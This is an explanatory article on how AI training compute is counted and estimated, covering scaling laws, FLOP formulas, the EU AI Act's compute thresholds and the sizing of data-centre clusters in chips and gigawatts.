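# How training compute and cluster size came to define AI progress and policy

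## What compute is and why AI came to be counted in it

In AI, "compute" means both computing power and the amount of calculation it delivers. Companies quote it when they announce models and data centres, forecasters extrapolate it, the United States restricts the export of chips with too much of it, and several laws put duties on developers whose training runs pass a set total. Measuring AI by compute became common mostly between 2018 and 2022, and a blog post, a short essay and two series of experiments did much to spread the practice.

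The systems that people measure this way are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of them. Training means finding good values for the parameters. For a language model, the computer runs a stretch of text through the formula to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one), which is called the forward pass. It then runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter to improve the guess. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished network. The parameters stay fixed, and the computer repeatedly runs only the forward pass to produce an answer.

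Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. One such step on real numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure an amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. The GTX 580, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2010, had a top speed of about 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Two of these cards, running for five to six days, used roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train AlexNet, the program that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012. The card's speed and the FLOP total both come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which states its totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time, so it measures an amount. "FLOPs" usually means a total and "FLOPS" usually means a speed, but many writers use either for both.

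Totals for modern models are written in powers of ten, where each step up in the exponent (an order of magnitude) means ten times as much calculation. Most of the estimates in circulation come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25 and Google's Gemini Ultra, released later that year, at 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, reached about 5 × 10^26 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. A single GTX 580 at top speed would need about 6,000 years to do the calculations for GPT-3's training and ten million years for Grok 4's. Outsiders have to estimate because developers often keep the exact figures private, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes.

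### OpenAI's count of 2018

OpenAI, then a non-profit research institute in San Francisco, published *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. The post names three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, data, and the compute available for training. It focuses on compute because algorithms and data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". It does not rank compute above the other two drivers. OpenAI wrote that in many domains more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance, but conceded that massive amounts of it sometimes just expose the shortcomings of current algorithms.

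OpenAI chose to count the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Its researchers picked about fifteen well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose papers gave enough detail, and estimated each total to within a factor of two or three. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that the British laboratory DeepMind unveiled in 2017, the total rose more than 300,000-fold. The line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the rise would have been about sevenfold. Chips had become faster, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more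 chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

The figure spread quickly. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) appeared the day after the post, which first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that wording. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports that by July OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives to expect the trend to continue for another five years. Carey doubted this. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that, if the trend held, the cost of the largest run would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, even a company able to spend $20 billion on a single experiment would fall behind the trend within about four and a half years.

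An appendix to OpenAI's post lists recent results that took very little compute, including the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design now used in nearly all large language models. Training the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860, some 20,000 times as much. A ranking of 2017 research by compute would have put the Transformer near the bottom, though it proved more consequential than AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI later measured gains in efficiency, which a count of FLOP leaves out. Its *AI and efficiency* found that the Transformer matched an earlier translation system with 61 times less training compute, three years after that system appeared.

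### How fast the totals grow

OpenAI based its trend on only fifteen data points. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found a slower rate. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with Moore's law. After 2010, as deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) took over, it doubled about every six months. The paper also treats separately a small group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015, that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than their contemporaries but whose compute grew more slowly. The table compares these results with OpenAI's and with the current figure from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*; the last column restates each doubling time as growth per year.

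| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 15 well-known results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
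| Epoch AI | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The estimates differ largely because they include different models. OpenAI fitted a single trend to all its models, ending with AlphaGo Zero, which was an outlier. A trend that starts at AlphaGo Zero shows almost no growth. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years before. Epoch AI later found that AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master could distort the whole frontier trend by themselves. These two are also hard to compare with language models, because most of their compute went to simulating games to generate training data. Treating the large models as a separate group has a weakness too, because Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first chose which systems belonged in the group by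 intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical test.

The 3.4-month figure, which people still quote, describes a short period and a handful of systems. Four- to fivefold growth a year has held up better. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4× a year, Epoch AI got 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023, compared with its estimates of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. For frontier language models, Epoch AI now gives 5× a year, or roughly a 10,000-fold rise since 2020, and attributes it to more chips running in parallel, longer training and better chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

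### Scaling laws

Ten months after OpenAI's post, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, ended up beating methods that build in human knowledge of the task. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he said hand-built knowledge helped at first but then held progress back until an approach that used far more computation overtook it.

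Unlike that essay, a scaling law lets people estimate what error a model trained on a particular budget would have. It is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The error is called the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

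Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, trained a long series of language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted loss against compute. With both axes in powers of ten the points lay close to a straight line. For a model of the best size for its budget, the line is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and C₀ a constant that came out at 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. In words, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, wherever the developer starts. The exponent is tiny, so the returns are poor in absolute terms: halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Put GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP into the formula and the loss comes to about 1.77, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17 per cent on the right token. With ten times the budget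 it falls to 1.58, or 21 per cent. (The constant depends on the training text and on how one cuts it into tokens, so this is an illustration and not a measurement of GPT-3.)

Compute was an attractive measure of AI because loss fell so regularly as compute grew. Kaplan and colleagues found that this relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, though they expected it to flatten eventually because human text can't be predicted perfectly. The relation is a curve fitted to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one experimental setting to another. Whether lower loss still brings matching gains in ability is a separate question.

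A regular curve matters because developers usually can't train a large model at several sizes and keep the best. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers usually know in advance how many chips they have and for how long, and can usually train the large model only once. They can, however, train many small models, fit the curve, and use it to estimate the model size and quantity of text that should make the best use of those chips.

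The two teams reached different answers. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting extra compute mainly into model size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and GPT-3 and several larger models after it were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models to check it. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine amounts of compute and, for each, varied the model's size and adjusted the amount of text to match. A model that is too small cannot represent enough, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. All three methods gave nearly the same rule, that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Hoffmann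 and colleagues attributed the earlier result partly to training settings that Kaplan and colleagues had held fixed for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

DeepMind then tested the rule at full scale. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Comparing the two models by FLOP alone would miss this difference.

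The paper also estimates how much compute and training text a model of a given size should get. A model with one billion parameters calls for about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP and 20 billion tokens, one with ten billion for 1.2 × 10^22 and 205 billion, and one with a trillion for 1.3 × 10^26 and 21 trillion, or roughly 20 tokens per parameter in each case. The figures for the largest models are extrapolations, since Gopher and Chinchilla were the only comparable runs at large scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted with their third method, but it reports that other teams have confirmed the rule that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, with fewer tokens per parameter when the text is of higher quality.

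Developers have since deliberately departed from the list. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, against an optimum of about 200 billion. Meta used some 75 times the recommended compute for a model of that size. The extra training is paid for once, while a small model stays cheap to run, so a company that expects many users may sensibly accept a higher loss than the same training compute could achieve with a larger model.

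## Counting the operations in a training run

Nearly every published FLOP total comes from one of two formulas, one based on the size of the model and the amount of training text, the other on the number of chips and how long they ran. OpenAI used both for its 2018 trend in training compute, and the European Union now lets developers choose between them.

### Counting from the model

For a large language model the usual rule is

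training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the loss would change if each layer's parameters changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four more. Kaplan and colleagues used this figure in their scaling-law work, and an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, contains the same reasoning. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The table of models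 in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

The rule leaves out most of the operations in attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same stretch of text. The number of these operations per token grows with the length of the stretch. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives a count of 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the stretch in tokens, d is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), and L is the number of layers.

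Llama 3.1 405B, the 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, shows when this matters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) lists 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For most of the run, Meta used sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, at which attention adds only 4 per cent to the simple rule's count. At 131,072 tokens, the longest Meta used, it would add about 67 per cent. Meta used the longer sequences only for the last 800 billion or so tokens of the run, and lengthened them in stages. Even if all 800 billion had come at full length, the total would have risen by only about 3 per cent.

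Estimators also have to agree on what one operation is. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, and some researchers count the pair as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two, because chip makers do the same when they quote top speeds. It also warns that profilers, the programs that count operations automatically, can greatly overcount or undercount. Conventions differ in smaller ways too. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one 8,192-token stretch, which is 9 per cent more than the simple rule gives. Most of the gap disappears if the estimate includes the whole attention calculation, even the half that a model predicting the next token can skip.

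Multiplying by every parameter works only for a dense model, in which each token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times the correct figure and more than the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

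### Counting from the hardware

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The peak is the speed on the chip's datasheet, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format. Confusing the two formats therefore makes a compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

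Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because developers can't divide the work perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI recommends assuming 30 per cent for large language models when there is no better estimate, and 40 per cent for other networks. The rates it collected from real projects range from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. Small runs can also reach high utilisation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 128 H100s. That is 56 per cent of the datasheet peak, and 70 per cent of the 794.5 trillion that one engineering handbook gives as the most an H100 can reach in practice.

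In its 2018 post, OpenAI applied both formulas to five older systems, usually assuming 33 per cent utilisation, and the results agreed well within the factor of two or three it allowed itself. For AlexNet, the estimate was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days from the model and 0.0058 from the hardware. The widest gap, 22 against 31, was for a project that used a neural network to design other networks. For all five systems, the researchers had published enough detail for both counts, which is rarer now.

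### Llama 3.1 405B counted both ways

Meta disclosed the inputs to both formulas for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes it the best large example. It trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the model is dense, so

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget that Meta states in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

For the hardware count, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. (The 39.3 million hours that people sometimes quote cover three models of different sizes.) At the BF16 peak, those hours could have delivered at most

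30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The two counts agree if utilisation was about 35 per cent. Some utilisation figure would reconcile almost any two counts, so this one needs to be checked against Meta's measurements. Meta measured 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent during the stage with the longest texts. These figures cover only the time when training was running, and it often stopped. Over one 54-day period Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. The run still made useful progress more than 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying 41 per cent by 90 per cent gives 37 per cent. The small remaining difference can't be explained from the model card, which gives only a single total.

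An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours would have estimated the compute reasonably well. Epoch AI's default utilisation of 30 per cent gives 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 13 per cent too low, while assuming 50 per cent gives 5.5 × 10^25, which is 45 per cent too high.

### How large a model 10^25 FLOP trains

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula for a model with N parameters becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so a run of 10^25 FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens.

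With more text per parameter, a much smaller model reaches the same total. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. A dense model trained on that much text would reach 10^25 FLOP with 107 billion parameters. *UberWeb* reports that the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family were trained on 36 trillion tokens, and with that much text a dense model would need only 46 billion parameters to reach 10^25. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved, its 16,384 H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in less than 18 days.

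### What belongs in the total

To use either formula, someone must first decide which calculations to count. Before releasing a model, a developer may abandon a run, test dozens of small designs, generate training text with another model and continue training after the main run. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no standard method exists. They would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general text, and exclude post-training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the better ones.

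Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so no comparable evidence supports adding the rest. Fine-tuning uses little compute, usually around 1 per cent of pre-training and at most about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. And many different companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would need constant revision. But Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, which I think is the best argument against their proposal.

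The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, use the broader count. To decide whether a model falls in the systemic-risk class, a provider adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, it counts only the compute that directly changed the parameters. The annex classifies the doubtful cases as follows.

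| Compute spent on | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes) that is not public | Yes, including the samples thrown away |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
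| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that failed | No |
| Training a parent model whose abilities the developer passes on by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

In the European Commission's example on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Compute from failed experiments isn't counted, because they help only through what people learn from them. The annex doesn't mention full training runs that a developer abandons, but the same reasoning would normally exclude them. If the developer restarts from an abandoned run's saved parameters, that run's compute counts.

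Reinforcement learning is harder to fit to the list. The annex counts the parameter updates but not the training of the reward model. It doesn't list the model's own attempts by name, but they look like non-public synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count too, even for bad attempts. It is unclear whether the compute for running the reward model counts. These questions matter little for a developer that uses 1 per cent of its compute after pre-training, but they could determine whether a model crosses the threshold if its developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

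The exclusion for parent models is the most generous. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models during post-training. Pre-training the 8-billion-parameter version took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the simple rule, and under the Commission's list, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count toward this total. The developer does count the compute used to generate any private training text with the larger model, but that is much less.

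Companies that modify someone else's model also have to count operations. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

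### How accurate the count has to be

Providers may use either formula, or any other method, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. The European Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training ends. A provider who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

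Two details in the annex suggest that the 30 per cent margin is harder to meet than it sounds. The first concerns long texts. Kaplan and colleagues left out the part of attention compute that grows with text length, but only when a model's width was well above a twelfth of that length. In a footnote, the Commission replaces the width with the number of parameters. Practically every language model passes that test, since the threshold is only about 83,000 parameters even for a million-token text. A provider that trained mostly on very long texts could follow the footnote and still leave out much of its compute.

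The second is one of the Commission's own worked examples. The annex estimates the compute behind eight unnamed models to support the guide figure of 10^23 FLOP for what counts as a general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* also gives. Model H has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100s. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission estimates that it used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, a model that small would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest amount for any other model in the annex. More likely, the chips ran far below 50 per cent or the hours covered more than the final training run. *UberWeb* lists Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which is the same size, at 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of Model H's figures. A provider who relied on GPU-hours alone could misestimate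 its compute by far more than 30 per cent.

### What outsiders can know

Meta is unusual among large developers in publishing parameters, tokens, GPU-hours and utilisation for the same model, but according to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, it did not fully document the training process. With a closed model, outsiders often have neither the parameters nor the tokens, so they can't use the first formula and have to piece together the inputs to the second.

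Epoch AI looks for the type of chip, the number of chips and how long the developer used them, then fills any gaps with typical values. If the chip is unknown, it uses the average speed of the chips that researchers reported in the same year. If the number format is unknown, it assumes that a large company used the fastest one, because a company has good reason to optimise an expensive run. By contrast, when Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, most said that they just started their runs and waited. The assumed format can affect the estimate more than anything else. In Epoch AI's averages for 2021, chips were nearly six times as fast in 16-bit formats as in 32-bit ones.

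Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth in training compute uses its records of chips and run lengths, but leaves utilisation out of the main results because the data are poor and the effect seems small. That is reasonable for a trend over several years, since a factor of 1.5 is small compared with growth of 4× or 5× a year. For a single model near a legal threshold, however, the same factor can determine whether the model is over it.

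The largest estimate that Epoch AI has published is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4. At Llama 3.1 405B's utilisation, that would take about 400 million H100-hours, 13 times what Meta used for that model. If an estimator got the chip count, running time and utilisation each wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 3.4, though some of the errors usually cancel. Grok 4 is also a 2025 model. Growth of 5× a year would put the largest run of 2026 near 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but that figure extrapolates a trend and is not an estimate for any particular model.

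Epoch AI has asked researchers to report their training compute so that others don't have to estimate it. Its *Please Report Your Compute* argues that consistent reporting would help show how much of AI's improvement comes from scale and how much from better algorithms. Under EU rules, the European Commission can demand information from providers, but it has also promised to protect their trade secrets, so it may have accurate totals while everyone else still relies on estimates.

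## Sizing a cluster in chips, speed and gigawatts

Estimating a training run's compute from its hardware requires the number of chips and the speed of each. Companies rarely give both for a whole data centre. One may announce 200,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI calculation) and another a gigawatt of power, and analysts convert both into H100-equivalents. Each conversion requires an assumption about the chip, the number format or the building, and a wrong assumption can easily double the answer.

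### One cluster in several units

Counting chips was enough to compare clusters when most developers bought the same one. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, each with a top speed of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Since then Nvidia has brought out several faster chips, Google and Amazon have designed their own, and owners run old chips alongside new ones. Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, contains three types of chip. In September 2026 Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX had bought xAI that February, said the site held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to Live Trading News' *SpaceX*.

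Those 230,000 chips are not equally fast. An H200 has the same top speed as an H100 and more memory, while a GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast. Weighting each chip by its speed gives

150,000 + 50,000 + (30,000 × 2.5) = 275,000 H100-equivalents

and Epoch AI has 280,000 in its own table of sites. Here is the same cluster in the other common units.

| Unit | Colossus 1 | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
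| Chips | 230,000 | Add up the GPUs, whatever their type |
| H100-equivalents | about 275,000 | Weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100 |
| FLOP/s | 5.4 × 10^20 in 8-bit, 2.7 × 10^20 in 16-bit | Multiply the H100-equivalents by an H100's peak |
| Chip power | about 180 MW | Add up the power ratings of the GPUs alone |
| IT power | about 340 MW | Add the rest of the servers and the network |
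| Facility power | about 480 MW | Add cooling and electrical losses |

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but a working H100 needs about twice that because of the other processors, memory and networking that support it. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, when it held 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) at peak load, which it takes to be 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs take about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's power.

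Electricity became a measure of AI because companies started to run short of it, and its supply now largely decides where they can build. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average US power generation, but half of France's and 90 per cent of the United Kingdom's. Power is also easier than chips to estimate from outside, because satellite photographs show a data centre's cooling units but not the chips inside.

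The figures in the speed row are easy to misread for two reasons. First, sources use different number formats. Epoch AI uses 8-bit peaks because it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists Colossus, when it had 200,000 chips, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit. Second, Nvidia's datasheet speeds are usually higher by another factor of two because they assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that doesn't help in most work.

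Even careful analysts sometimes mix the formats. Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would have more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster. Its figure for Abilene, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, corresponds to a million H100-equivalents in 8-bit, but its figure for the A100s in GPT-4's cluster is a 16-bit speed. With 16-bit speeds for both, the ratio is about 130.

Chip names can also be ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a package with two GPUs, so "110,000 GB200s" could mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean the number of GPUs, and the power estimates for Musk's sites make sense only if the figures count GPUs.

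### What a gigawatt buys

Suppose a company has one gigawatt of IT power and fills it with H100s at 1.4 kW each, overhead included. That gives it about 714,000 chips. If it uses all of them on one training run for 90 days, at the 35 per cent utilisation that reconciled the two counts for Llama 3.1 405B, the total is

714,000 × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP

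or roughly 2 × 10^27. This is about 50 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and four times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

A newer chip changes the result. Colossus 2, SpaceX's second and larger site in Memphis, started with GB200s. Epoch AI's tables list it at 239 MW and 280,000 H100-equivalents for October 2025, which fits the 110,000 GB200s that Musk later listed there. Each GB200 chip needs about 2.2 kW of IT power, more than an H100, but performs 2.5 times as much computation. A gigawatt runs about 460,000 of them, and in 90 days they perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The company has a third fewer chips than it would with H100s, but 60 per cent more compute.

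The answer also depends on whether the company's gigawatt covers the whole facility or only the computers. If it covers the whole facility, a peak PUE of 1.4 means only 714 MW reaches the computers.

| One gigawatt of | Chip | Number of chips | FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | H100 | 714,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Facility power | H100 | 510,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| IT power | GB200 | 460,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
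| Facility power | GB200 | 330,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

These totals use 16-bit speeds. An 8-bit run at the same utilisation would double them. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, continues the pattern. Live Trading News cites an estimate by Tom's Hardware that 8.6 GW would power between 2.09 and 2.39 million Rubin GPUs, or roughly 260,000 per gigawatt.

As a result, the largest data centre by power need not be the largest by compute. In September 2024 Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had the most IT power of any that Epoch AI tracks, at 237 MW, but Colossus 1 had more computing capacity with 139 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. But Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents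 and New Carlisle about 0.8 million. Epoch AI's report on Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, published the same day and summarised in its *AI data centers*, describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but in February 2026 it already had 150 MW, about 16 per cent of Colossus 2's power, so Huawei's Ascend chips evidently deliver much less computing per watt.

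Since mid-2024, the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months in power and every seven months in H100-equivalents. That is growth of about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year, so computing speed per watt rose by around 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same figure for the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware. Tracking AI only in gigawatts misses that part of the growth.

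### Planned, permitted and operating power

Announcements usually describe a finished site, which may be years away or never exist. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that developers have announced since 2021, for AI and other uses. Of the projects announced between 2021 and 2024, 51 per cent were uncertain, delayed, stalled or cancelled, and only 12 per cent had a first phase running. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects half of all the proposed sites to be built and half of those to reach their projected power, so it concludes that about 25 per cent of the planned power will be used. That calculation seems to leave out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their projections, so the true share could be higher. Developers proposed 181 GW in 2025, twice as much as in 2024,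 and another 84 giant sites in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026).

Epoch AI is stricter and includes a planned site only once construction has started and it thinks completion is likely. Live Trading News still misread its database, citing it for the claim that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has 1,632 MW "live", when that is Epoch AI's projection for 2028. Epoch AI's figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin fell from 3.3 GW in late 2025 to 2,263 MW a year later, partly because the first figure was facility power and the second was IT power. At Epoch AI's default ratio for Microsoft, 2,263 MW of IT power would be about 2.7 GW for the whole facility, so either Epoch AI must also have revised its estimate or Microsoft must have changed its plans.

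Gigawatt figures can also describe power generation. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, defines "gigawatt-scale" facilities as ones designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more, so a large enough gas plant qualifies even if no chips are running. On-site generating capacity can also be much larger or smaller than the site's load. Stargate Abilene was to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection later, so the turbines' capacity would understate the finished site's power demand, and adding the capacity of the turbines and the grid connection together could count the same demand twice.

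Permits show what a company has asked to install, but its plans can change later. Epoch AI often uses air-quality permits for backup diesel generators because owners traditionally bought enough of them to power the whole site, but it warns that the largest AI data centres increasingly have far less backup than that. Companies can also install equipment before they get a permit, as Epoch AI thinks xAI may have done with gas turbines.

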